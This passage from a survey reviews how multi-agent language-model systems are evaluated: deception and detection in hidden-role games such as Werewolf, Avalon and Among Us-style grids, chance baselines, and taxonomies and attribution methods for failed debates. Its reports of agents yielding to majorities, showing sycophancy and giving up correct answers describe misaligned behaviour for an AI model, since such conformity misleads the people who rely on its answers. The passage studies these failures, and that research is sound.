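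The ten models and six hidden-role games make 60 combinations. In half of them, the lower end of the Wilson interval is at or below the chance rate, so the model has shown no reliable advantage over random choice. Nine of the ten models have at least one such game. Intervals that accounted for clustering would probably reach the chance rate in more combinations. With 60 comparisons, some of the apparent successes may also be luck.

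Players of The Resistance never vote to name a suspect, so He and colleagues look at the teams that leaders propose. A random team of two includes a spy 70 per cent of the time and a random team of three 90 per cent, and the average over the teams in SocialGym is 79 per cent. When leading for the Resistance, the three GPT models proposed a team with a spy 43 to 53 per cent of the time, and the other seven models did so 69 to 81 per cent of the time.

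That baseline is a little too easy to beat. A loyal leader knows it isn't a spy, so it can improve its odds by always putting itself on the team and choosing the rest at random. It would then include a spy in half of its teams of two and five-sixths of its teams of three, or about 65 per cent overall with the same mix of sizes. The GPT models beat this 65 per cent baseline too. Gemma3-4B's 69 per cent and Qwen3-4B's 71 per cent could come from choosing themselves.

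Votes on proposed teams provide a further check. GPT-5-mini approved 96 per cent of the teams without a spy and 73 per cent of those with one, so it could tell them apart to some extent but still approved most teams with a spy. Gemma3-4B approved 78 per cent of the teams without a spy and 99 per cent of those with one.

### Why a correct vote may show little

In a game called Insider, the group has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. One player, the Insider, already knows the word and steers the others towards it. Afterwards they vote on who the Insider was. A random vote would be correct 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini voted correctly 27 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, did so 75 per cent of the time.

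Qwen3-1.7B's players caught the Insider far more often than chance would predict, but this is poor evidence that they were skilled at reading other players. They did well because they asked bad questions. Only 16 per cent of the questions got a yes, so the Insider usually had to name the word itself, which gave it away. One player then made an accusation, and the others copied it word for word. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so nothing singled out the Insider.

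Werewolf has a similar complication, because the rules give the seer information. He et al. replayed the game without its discussion phase, keeping the same models, seats and roles. The seers still voted for a werewolf 60 per cent of the time. The other villagers' rate fell from 53 per cent to 40 per cent, about the 41 per cent expected from random voting. The win rate of GPT-5-mini's villages fell from 96 per cent to 30 per cent.

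Removing the discussion also removes the reasoning that a model writes out while talking, so He and colleagues ran a third condition in which each player wrote its reasoning privately instead of sending a message. GPT-5-mini's villages won 22 per cent of those runs, so the benefit came from what the other players said. This is strong evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of social reasoning, because much of the benefit may have come from the seer announcing what it had found. In that case, the other villagers would have had to believe the seer but not catch anyone in a lie.

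A group can also vote correctly and still lose the game because its discussion gave away the secret word. In Chameleon, neither GPT-5-mini nor GPT-4o ever gave the secret word as a clue, while five smaller models sometimes did. In the discussion, however, GPT-5-mini's players named the word in 70 per cent of runs and GPT-4o's in 96 per cent. They did so while explaining their suspicions, because the easiest way to explain why a clue looked wrong was to say what the other clues had in common. In one run the clues were "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and a player pointed out that they all suggested rugby.

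The Chameleon could read the other players' messages. When it was caught, it guessed the secret word 63 per cent of the time if a player had named the word and 15 per cent if nobody had. GPT-5-mini put 82 per cent of its votes on the Chameleon in the tournament, but when it played against itself, the Chameleon won all 30 runs. The prompt listed the Chameleon among the participants in the discussion but did not warn the players that it could read their messages. Adding the warning would help show whether the models failed to consider what the Chameleon knew or only failed to notice that it was present.

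### Votes without discussion in SocialGrid

In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) left out discussion to test whether models can identify opponents from their behaviour alone. Their game resembles the video game Among Us. Five crewmates move around a grid of rooms doing tasks while two impostors try to kill them unseen. In the main tests, software suggests routes to the players so that poor navigation does not interfere with the test. At regular intervals, everyone votes and gives every other player a trust score from 0 (certainly an impostor) to 1 (certainly a crewmate). Shindo and colleagues also describe players making statements when they vote, which seems inconsistent with their account of a game without communication.

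With all seven players alive, two of a crewmate's six possible targets are impostors, so a random vote would hit one 33 per cent of the time. Averaged over 36 pairings of models, the crewmates' votes hit an impostor 29.9 per cent of the time. Shindo and colleagues conclude that the models detect deception no better than chance and that larger models do no better than smaller ones.

The same study also analyses all 64,184 crewmate votes together, but it gives the hit rate as 40.2 per cent in one place and 43.1 per cent in another. A pooled rate can differ from an average over pairings because pooling gives more weight to pairings with more votes, but Shindo and colleagues do not explain why the gap is so large.

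The baseline also stays at 33 per cent, while the true chance rate rises to 40 per cent after one crewmate dies and 50 per cent after two. A pooled rate of about 40 per cent could therefore be above, below or equal to chance, depending on when the votes took place. The large number of votes doesn't help much, since they come from only 952 runs.

The trust scores give a firmer negative result. Shindo and colleagues grade them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a player gives and the truth, where lower is better. Against impostors played by GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model in the study, most models scored around 0.33, which is what random numbers between 0 and 1 would score. A crewmate that ignored the game and gave every other player a one-in-three probability of being an impostor would do better, scoring 0.22.

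Shindo and colleagues identify excessive trust as one of the failures. In 46.7 per cent of votes, the crewmate gave at least one impostor a trust score of 0.7 or more. With two impostors, uniformly random scores between 0 and 1 would do this 51 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7²). The figure alone is therefore not evidence that impostors had won anyone's trust. Comparing it with the trust that crewmates gave one another would be more informative.

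Each vote came with a short explanation, which Shindo and colleagues sorted by searching for key words.

| Reason given | Share of votes | Hit an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no evidence | 15.7% | 32.8% |
| Weak cues, such as erratic movement | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| Direct evidence, such as seeing a kill | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| Other | 9.0% | 31.5% |

Players rarely mentioned direct evidence, and they could see only four squares in each direction. A low hit rate might therefore mean that they reasoned badly about what they saw or that they saw very little. There is no equivalent of the full-information control, which here would be the score that a good reasoner would get from the same observations. The villagers in SocialGym also voted at about the chance rate when they couldn't talk, and some of the same models did well when they could talk.

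Shindo and colleagues ran SocialGrid with open models of 14 to 120 billion parameters and set several of them to reason briefly or not at all before answering. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that reason at length.

### Alliances and convergence

Votes can also show whether players keep their word. In Survivor and Dead Last, two SocialGym games without hidden roles, six players talk and vote one another out, so they need allies. He et al. picked out the messages in which a player called on others to vote against someone, and checked whether the caller's own next vote went to that person. It did 83 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. GPT-5-mini followed through on 92 per cent of its calls and Gemma3-4B on 59 per cent.

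A model that breaks its call by voting for a different target may still be coordinating well. Stronger models switched to another player's target once their own had lost support. Weaker models tended to break their calls by voting for somebody nobody had named.

Promises to an ally need a different baseline because a player keeps one by voting for anyone except that ally. Random voting would do that 73 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini kept 98 per cent of these promises, well above the baseline. Gemma3-4B kept 79 per cent, which is not distinguishable from chance with only 34 promises.

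After a call to vote, 65 per cent of the other players' votes went to the named target, compared with 24 per cent expected by chance. The votes converged, but the caller may not have caused this, because players may call for a vote against somebody the others already want to remove.

Dead Last can progress only if votes converge, because a player leaves only when a strict majority votes for the same target. If six players each chose one of the other five at random, four or more would agree on a target only about 4 per cent of the time. When three players remain, they must all propose the same division of 100 points or nobody gets any. They did so in 40 per cent of runs with discussion and 2 per cent of runs without it.

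In Survivor, the player with the most votes leaves, so even if everyone voted at random, 55 per cent of ballots would name the player who left. The actual share was 78 per cent with discussion and 62 per cent without it, or 23 and 7 percentage points above chance.

Suppose five agents each propose a rule in every round and then vote for one of the five proposals. If they voted at random, 20 per cent of the votes would be self-votes, so a much higher rate would suggest that agents favour their own work. To test whether agents return favours, an analyst might compare how often agent 2 votes for agent 1's proposal in the round after agent 1 supported agent 2 with how often it does so in other rounds. If the rates are 60 and 55 per cent, the evidence for reciprocity is the difference of 5 percentage points. A rate above 20 per cent isn't enough to show an alliance, because agent 1 may simply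 write good proposals.

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 188 games of Avalon. In one series, the same five agents played 50 games in a row, with roles redealt each game. All roles became public at the end of a game, and each agent then wrote notes about the others to read before later games.

After 20 games, Ellawela counted how often the notes described each player with positive words such as "trustworthy". Over the next 30 games, the two players with the most positive words got 150 places on approved mission teams, 45.6 per cent more than the 103 places for the two with the fewest. Excluding the times leaders chose themselves, the difference was 38 per cent. The agents referred to past games 105 times in their discussions, so they were evidently using their notes.

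This is suggestive, but it compares only four players in a single series. All five were copies of one model, so any differences in reputation must have come from the roles they drew, their speaking order, their names or chance. Alice had the best reputation, but a model might favour the name Alice, or the first name on a list, without remembering anything. Running several more series with the names rearranged, and making the same count in the 60 games that Ellawela ran without memory, would help separate reputation from these explanations.

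In their notes, Bob's fellow players called him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. They already knew his role when they wrote this, so it does not mean that they could have recognised it during play.

### Win rates and ratings

Many studies report wins instead of votes. A win is easy to record but hard to interpret, because it depends on the opponents and on which side the rules favour.

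GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89 per cent of their runs against the other models in SocialGym, but 37 per cent against villagers who were also GPT-5-mini.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, deal with part of this problem by taking the opponents' strength into account. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

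A player rated 200 points higher than its opponent should win about 76 per cent of the time. The method works fairly well within SocialGym. When He and colleagues recalculated each model's rating using only strong, middling or weak opponents, the rating changed by 8 points on average. But all those opponents came from the same ten models, and a rating has no fixed meaning outside the group of players that produced it.

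The rules can also favour one side. In *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents played Werewolf against identical agents, and the werewolves won 72 per cent of the time. A model that played mostly as a werewolf would therefore look strong. Researchers should have each model play both sides equally often and report the results for each side separately.

He and colleagues compare each model's ratings on the two sides with the results of random play. Random play gives the Chameleon a 200-point rating advantage, so a model rated 200 points higher as the Chameleon than as one of its opponents has not shown that it is especially good at deception. In The Resistance, random play favors neither side, so a gap between a model's two ratings is more informative. GPT-5-mini was rated 1,296 when it played for the Resistance and 1,076 as a spy, while Qwen2.5-3B was rated 603 for the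 Resistance and 1,050 as a spy. A single rating for the game would hide these differences. The correction is approximate because a game that is balanced for random players may not be balanced for skilled ones.

Errors can distort ratings more than either of these. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a public competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. In the final stage, half of the 882 Mafia games contained at least one invalid move, such as trying to protect a dead player. The harness corrected some of these errors, but others ended the game.

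The top-ranked agent among those using small open models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, and its opponents made errors in 129. In 61 games an opponent's error ended play. Games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so agents had little time to deceive or to detect deception. The organisers conclude that the Mafia rankings mostly reflect which agents survived other agents' mistakes. They suggest treating a ranking as a measure of reliability rather than strategy when more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length. Researchers can check both figures from an ordinary event log.

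### Human players and stronger models

Games against people would show how much a result depends on playing against other language models, which may share the same habits. Zhang and colleagues recruited 16 volunteers, each of whom played five games of Werewolf with four agents. The agents came from a pool of five types, including one that the team had trained to base its guesses about roles on specific things players had done. The volunteers spoke to a camera, and the agents replied through animated faces.

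| Player | Win rate | Votes received per game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45.2% | 0.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | 46.8% | 0.21 |
| Simplest agent in the pool | 20.0% | 3.45 |

The trained agent won about as often as the people did and attracted slightly less suspicion. The 80 games were shared among five types of agent, so the difference between it and the people could easily be due to chance. The table also combines villager and werewolf games, so a low vote count could come from either an innocent player who avoided suspicion or a werewolf who deceived everyone.

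In a separate test, agents had to name every other player's exact role after the second day's discussion. The trained agent was right 32.6 per cent of the time and the simplest one 22.4 per cent. These games had seven players: two werewolves, a seer, a guardian and three ordinary villagers. With everyone still in the game, an ordinary villager who called each of the other six "villager" would be right 33 per cent of the time. Training improved the agent's guesses, but they may not have been better than this rule.

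None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The best model in SocialGym was GPT-5-mini, and the Avalon study used GPT-5.1. Newer models may not share these models' failures at detecting opponents or keeping secrets. The methods for calculating chance rates and intervals apply to any model.

### Do games add to single-model tests?

Games cost much more to run than questionnaires and are harder to interpret, so it matters whether they reveal anything a questionnaire doesn't. On HiddenBench, a model's accuracy when working alone with all the facts was a poor predictor of how well its groups did. He et al. looked for a similar gap by comparing the ten models' SocialGym ratings with their scores on single-model tests. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

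| Games | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | ToMBench (theory of mind) | FANToM (theory of mind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matrix | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Matrix games are short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players choose among a few moves with fixed payoffs. The economic games here are a bargaining game and a card-trading game.

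Ten models are too few for the correlation of 0.90 to be good evidence that hidden-role games measure theory of mind, or that the games are redundant. The plausible range is about 0.6 to 0.98 for the 0.90 and about 0.35 to 0.95 for the 0.81, so theory-of-mind tests may predict success in these games no better than general knowledge does. The tests also overlap, since bigger and newer models tend to do better at everything. ToMBench and MMLU-Pro scores have a rank correlation of 0.83 across these ten models.

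The low correlations for the other games might mean those games measure something the questionnaires don't, or that their rankings are mostly noise. Split-half reliability helps distinguish these possibilities. He and colleagues randomly divided the runs into two halves, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings, adjusting for the smaller amount of data. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking was perfectly repeatable.

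| Games | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|
| Hidden-role | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 0.90 |
| Matrix | 0.89 |
| Economic | 0.68 |
| Social strategy (Survivor and Dead Last) | 0.55 |

A noisy ranking can correlate with another measure only up to about the square root of its reliability, which is 0.82 for the economic games and 0.94 for the matrix games. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain correlations near zero. The economic ranking is still a weak basis for conclusions, because GPT-5-mini was the only model that clearly differed from the rest.

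The matrix-game ranking is repeatable, but it may have little to do with social skill. Two of the four games are Rock-Paper-Scissors and a game of choosing the less popular option, and random play is hard to beat in both. The median model's rating in the matrix games was only 10 points above that of a random player, compared with 205 in the hidden-role games. A stable ranking in such games could reflect fixed habits, such as always opening with the same move. He and colleagues suggest that these games measure complementary social skills, which is possible, but a low correlation with other tests doesn't establish it.

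Behaviour within the games may add more information than the ratings do. Models that kept the location secret in Spyfall, a game in which everyone but a spy knows the location, also tended to do well on FANToM (a correlation of 0.91) and on a privacy test called PrivacyLens (0.65). The secret-keeping measures in Spyfall and Chameleon correlated less strongly with general knowledge tests (0.34 to 0.51). These differences are also uncertain because they come from only ten models.

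Another weakness of the Chameleon measure is that it counts only the secrets that players gave away in their clues. GPT-4o therefore gets a perfect score, even though it named the secret word in the discussion in 96 per cent of its runs. He et al. found this by searching the discussions for the word. None of the questionnaires in the comparison would have predicted that a model could keep a secret when giving a clue and then reveal it while explaining a vote.

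## Coding conversations and locating the cause of a failure

A harness can check a vote against the players' roles, but it can't classify a message as sharing evidence, repeating somebody else's view or changing the subject. To count such things, either people or language models can read the messages and sort them into categories, which social scientists call coding.

The analyst first decides whether to label messages, rounds or whole runs, then defines each label, gives an example of it, and adds a "none of these" option. In the invented evacuation log, agent 1 proposed West City because its hotels were ready, which fits the label "proposal with a reason". Agent 2's reply fits "agreement without a reason". Anyone can check these labels against the text. "Gave in to pressure" would be a poor label because it is a guess about why agent 2 agreed.

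At least two readers should label the same sample without consulting each other. The percentage of labels on which they agree can be misleading, because readers who give nearly everything the same common label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Priya Pitre, Jun Hou and colleagues, a language model labelled 304 debates twice for premature consensus, in which agents agree before anyone has checked the answer. The two sets of labels matched for 81.2 per cent of the debates. The model found premature consensus in about 44 per cent of debates, and two readers who each marked 44 per cent at random would agree about 51 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.812 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507),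 or 0.62. These labels can be used to compare large sets of debates, but the label on any one debate is unreliable, since about one in five changed on the second reading.

The readers should also not know whether the run succeeded, because four agents who agree after one message look efficient if they were right and hasty if they were wrong. Removing the score and the reference answer from the transcript makes the labelling only partly blind to the outcome, since a reader who can solve the problem will still know who was right.

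### A taxonomy of failed debates

Pitre and colleagues ran groups of three, five or seven agents on 7,300 tasks from eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require several sources. The agents used open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In a standard debate, each agent answered alone in round 1 and then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. The debate ended when the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator chose an answer. The groups were wrong in 3,543 cases, and the taxonomy comes from the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

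The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and used the transcripts to find narrower ones. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed run on a card and proposed three to eight short tags, such as "ignored evidence", each with a supporting passage. Software merged near-duplicate tags, and the model assigned each remaining tag to a broad category or left it unmapped. GPT-4.1-mini could propose a new label when unmapped tags formed a coherent cluster. The team also split very large labels into finer ones. The published list has 26 labels, three of which have subdivisions.

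| Category | Share of failed runs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | Persistent wrong framing after a correction |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | Premature consensus |
| Coordination | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | Failure to find or match the needed evidence |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption or guess |
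| Communication | 14.2% | Contribution with little useful content |

One run can have several labels, and the counts depend heavily on how the definitions divide similar behaviour. "Sycophancy", which includes agreeing with a majority instead of evaluating its claim, appears in one run. "Social convergence without verification", which includes agreeing because others agree, appears in 1,053. The first count therefore doesn't show that sycophancy is rare.

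To validate the taxonomy, three people described what went wrong in each of 200 failed runs before seeing the categories. Of the errors they described, 98.1 per cent fitted one of the six categories and 93.4 per cent fitted a specific label. The same three people then labelled the runs using the taxonomy. Their agreement was 0.82 for the categories and 0.73 for specific labels, measured as the number of labels two people shared divided by the total number of different labels either used.

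The automatic labels had a micro-F1 of 0.91 against the categories people agreed on. Micro-F1 is twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels in both sets. A high score is easier to get here because some categories apply to almost every run. If the people used the categories about as often as the table shows, a program that gave every run the five most common ones would score about 0.77. Everyone involved also knew that the runs had failed, so the validation doesn't show whether that knowledge influenced the labels.

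### The same errors in successful debates

Errors found in failed runs may not be what made them fail. Pitre and colleagues therefore sampled 500 debates that had lasted more than one round and ended in a correct answer, and asked GPT-5.4-nano to list any errors without showing it the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of the debates. The failure rates below exclude programming tasks and are weighted to match the mix of datasets in the successful sample.

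| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Use of tools and evidence | 39% | 38% | 1.0 |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% | 1.8 |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% | 2.6 |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% | 3.5 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% | 7.5 |

Without the successful runs for comparison, reasoning errors would look like a cause of failure in a third of cases. Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed groups differ from successful ones more in whether they recover from mistakes than in whether they make them.

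The two sets of debates were labelled with different prompts, so the ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. The prompt for failed runs stated that the run had failed and instructed the model to explain why, focusing on communication, coordination, tool use and recovery. It did not mention reasoning, so the model may have missed reasoning errors. Communication errors were more common in successful debates (34.6 per cent) than in failed ones (18.4 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the difference in prompts and interpret only the large gaps.

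The recovery category is also partly circular. One of its labels, "failed recovery after disagreement", applies when agents notice a disagreement but do not reach a correct final answer. A standard debate continues past round 1 only if the agents have not agreed, so a wrong answer after several rounds almost automatically meets this definition. The 94.9 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how the agents behaved.

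For a later part of the study, Pitre and colleagues redefined recovery failure so that it did not depend on the outcome. It now meant that nobody settled a visible disagreement on its merits, and that the debate either stayed split or ended because of a majority, a vote, stated confidence, authority or one side going quiet. A model applied this definition to 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question. It also looked for premature consensus and for failure to recover after an agent gave no answer. All three errors were about equally common in correct and incorrect debates.

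In the earlier comparison, premature consensus was 3.5 times as common in failures as in successes. The paired debates also used a different labelling model and stricter definitions, so it isn't clear which change removed the gap. They are still the better comparison because they hold the question constant and label both sides by the same procedure, and they give little support to the idea that premature consensus distinguishes failures from successes. Persistent wrong framing, the error with the largest ratio, was not among the three.

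Other measures use only the agents' stated positions and reasoning, not the outcome. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) have each agent state a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. Their engagement score multiplies the size of each change of position by a model's rating of the reasoning, from 0 to 1, and averages the results. For example, a change from −1 to 1 with reasoning rated 0.5 scores 1 before averaging. These scores suit debates with no correct answer, such as those about city planning, but they rely on a model's judgement of how good the reasoning is.

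### The order in which errors appear

In the failed debates, reasoning and framing errors were more common in round 1 than in round 2, when agents first saw one another's answers and consensus errors increased. Recovery failures made up a larger share of the errors in later rounds. Some of this follows from the procedure, since agents can't conform to answers they haven't seen. The peak in total errors in round 2 is more informative. Every debate in the corpus had both rounds, so a change in the number of debates didn't cause the peak.

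Pitre and colleagues also tested whether some errors tend to follow others. After premature consensus first appeared, agents later ignored a tool result in 11.6 per cent of cases. In debates without premature consensus, counting from the same round, the rate was about 4.2 per cent. This second rate is calculated from the lift, the ratio of the first rate to the second, which was 2.79.

A high percentage can come with a low lift. Premature consensus followed an ignored tool result in 70.7 per cent of cases, but the lift was only 1.37, because premature consensus was common in failed debates in general (about 52 per cent in the comparison).

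A lift also doesn't show that one error caused the other. Agents can ignore a tool result only if they have tools, and failed groups with tools had a higher share of consensus errors. The comparison matches debates by round and length but apparently not by access to tools, so tool access could account for part of the 2.79 lift.

### Retrieval, team size and hierarchy

Pitre and colleagues estimated the effect of each design choice by comparing configurations that differed only in that choice, on the same questions. Retrieval, which lets agents look up source documents, had by far the largest effect. On two datasets of questions that require several sources, it cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction was about 33 to 44 percentage points.

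Increasing group size from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors fell, but groups more often failed to recover after an agent gave no answer. Groups with a supervisor switched between answers less but were not right more often. Assigning roles had no detectable effect.

The raw scores give a different impression of roles, but comparing them mixes the effect of the roles with the effect of more information. On HotpotQA, one of the two datasets, a group of three agents got 39 per cent of questions right from the question alone and 71 per cent when they had roles. One of those roles was an evidence reader with access to source text.

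### Correct answers lost in debate

Discussion can also make a group abandon a correct answer. The table compares the majority answer in round 1 with the final answer, using all runs.

| Dataset | First majority right | Final answer right | Correct minority overruled | Correct minority prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 37% | 48% | 16% | 6% |
| HotpotQA (several sources) | 41% | 61% | 12% | 10% |
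| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54% | 66% | 9% | 7% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7% | 63% | 2% | 0.4% |
| MuSiQue (several sources) | 21% | 36% | 15% | 6% |
| Ethics | 71% | 62% | 29% | 2% |
| All six | 39% | 56% | 14% | 6% |

The final answer was right more often than the first majority on every dataset except Ethics, where groups lost more correct answers than they gained. The MedQA improvement probably overstates how often debate corrected wrong answers. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would be right far more than 7 per cent of the time, and about half of MedQA debates included an agent that gave no answer, so many of the "recoveries" may just be groups that finally produced an answer.

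Agents that were right but outnumbered lost about 70 per cent of the time. They lost 59 per cent of the time in groups of three and 88 per cent in groups of seven, perhaps because one correct agent among seven faces more opposition. Correct minorities still did better with discussion than with a simple vote on the first answers, which would overrule all of them. To find out how much of the loss comes from a pull towards the majority, an experimenter would have to vary what the other agents say.

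Stated confidence doesn't indicate which agents are worth listening to. It rose by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. By the final round, it averaged 89 in the debates that ended wrong and 93 in the others.

### Predicting errors before they happen

Pitre and colleagues used the 152 pairs of debates to train an early-warning model that predicts after each round whether one of the three errors will begin in the next. They tested it on pairs left out of its training. The model uses 40 features of the agents' answers and confidence, such as the size of the majority and how many agents have just switched answers, but not the text of their messages.

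| Error | Errors caught in advance | Warnings that were right | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 69% | 60% | 66% | 56% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 70% | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| Failed recovery after no answer | 74% | 88% | 89% | 69% |

The paper's introduction calls the share of errors caught "very high", which is an overstatement for 69 to 74 per cent. The model's best result is for recovery after no answer, but a rule that warns whenever an agent fails to answer does about as well, catching 92 per cent of cases with 74 per cent of its warnings right. The labels the model predicts were about as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones, so a warning does little to predict whether the group will reach a wrong answer.

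### MAST and the problem of shared labels

The most widely used earlier taxonomy is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It was developed from 150 traces and then used to annotate more than 1,600. Its fourteen failure types fall into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. MAST divides the same events differently from the taxonomy of Pitre and colleagues. Many of its traces come from agents that write software or use tools in assigned roles, whereas Pitre and colleagues mainly studied debates.

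| Event | MAST group | Likely category in Pitre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An agent loses the conversation history | System design | Coordination |
| Agents ignore a reviewer's correction | Misalignment | Recovery |
| A correct minority gives way to its peers | Misalignment | Consensus |
| A later agent accepts weak evidence unchecked | Verification | Tools and evidence |

Changing the taxonomy can therefore change which problem appears to be the main one, even if the agents don't change. MAST's failure categories are closer to the parts of a system that a developer could repair, while "recovery" and "consensus" describe stages of a discussion.

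Even studies that use MAST don't always define its codes the same way. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses code 2.4 for withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes it as agents converging on different interpretations of the same target. The first paper uses code 2.1 for role violations, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) uses it for a conversation that resets. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match.

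*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* also found failures that MAST doesn't cover, in groups whose members keep private state and serve different people. In one, an agent has a useful capability that the others never discover. MAST's types for lost or reset conversations, in turn, depend on a shared process, which those groups don't have.

### Using the communication structure to diagnose failures

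Liu and colleagues tested whether a model diagnoses failures better when it knows how the agents communicate. They distinguish a pipeline, a central hub, direct exchange between equals, and a shared message pool. In one example, agents with a shared pool are building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asks the tester to check incomplete files, but the tester adds tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and those tests pass the next review. The last exchange looks fine by itself, so a reader can see the failure only by knowing that the tester could see the earlier request.

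The diagnosing model received the trace, the type of structure, a short description of that structure's typical failures, and how often each MAST failure type had occurred with it in separate data. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the fourteen types so that rare types count as much as common ones. A small model improved from 0.173 to 0.350 and a stronger one from 0.372 to 0.399.

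These 851 traces came from three frameworks, each with only one structure, so the information about structure also identified the framework. The small model may have benefited mostly from being told which failures were common in that framework. On a second set of traces, with faults that the researchers inserted and a different mix of structures, the small model gained far less, from 0.304 to 0.321. The stronger model gained slightly more than before, from 0.320 to 0.356.

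### Naming the responsible agent and step

Knowing the type of failure doesn't tell a developer which agent to fix. Failure attribution tries to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its standard definition. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent *i* at step *t* is a decisive error if

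*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that action corrected) = 0

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from failed runs of 127 systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating 184 of these runs. If several actions in a run qualify as the cause of the failure, the earliest is the answer. The experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their first-round labels and settled these by discussion.

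Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o either read a whole log at once or go through it step by step and stop at the first mistake. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated both methods with a newer model, GLM-5.2, and added their own.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 54% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 32% | 14% |
| GLM-5.2, whole log | 63% | 18% |
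| GLM-5.2, step by step | 47% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72% | 53% |

The first three rows give equal weight to automatically generated systems and a hand-built one, while the others pool all the logs. Pooling would raise the random step score to about 14 per cent, so the best GPT-4o method was barely better than chance at finding the step that caused the failure. Naming the right agent is much easier because an agent may act many times in a run.

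DeFA first maps which steps use information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks a model to choose the decisive step. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table of the rankings, which included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, an assistant left that film out when comparing the lists, and at step 19 the group gave the wrong answer, five. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also traces how errors spread, and separately detects loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. On the benchmark's two parts, the method's step accuracy was 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points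 higher than the best earlier result it was compared with.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's builders collected 12,326 failures by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time, and it named the right agent in 85.4 per cent of the 89 runs that count towards that score. But GLM-5.2 found the right step 69.7 per cent of the time just by reading the whole log, compared with 18 per cent on the original benchmark. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, or the original benchmark's labels may be less reliable.

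A fair test also has to hide clues that a developer wouldn't have. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the reference answer and removes data that would reveal where the benchmark's builders inserted the error.

Attribution may still be useful when individual answers are unreliable. On logs from the hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures, which is enough for a developer to know where to start.

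### Replaying a run with one step changed

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, but the Who&When annotators judged what would have happened instead of running it. High accuracy on Who&When therefore means agreement with experts' opinions about causes. The "counterfactual verification" in Liao and colleagues' method is also a judgement, made by a model.

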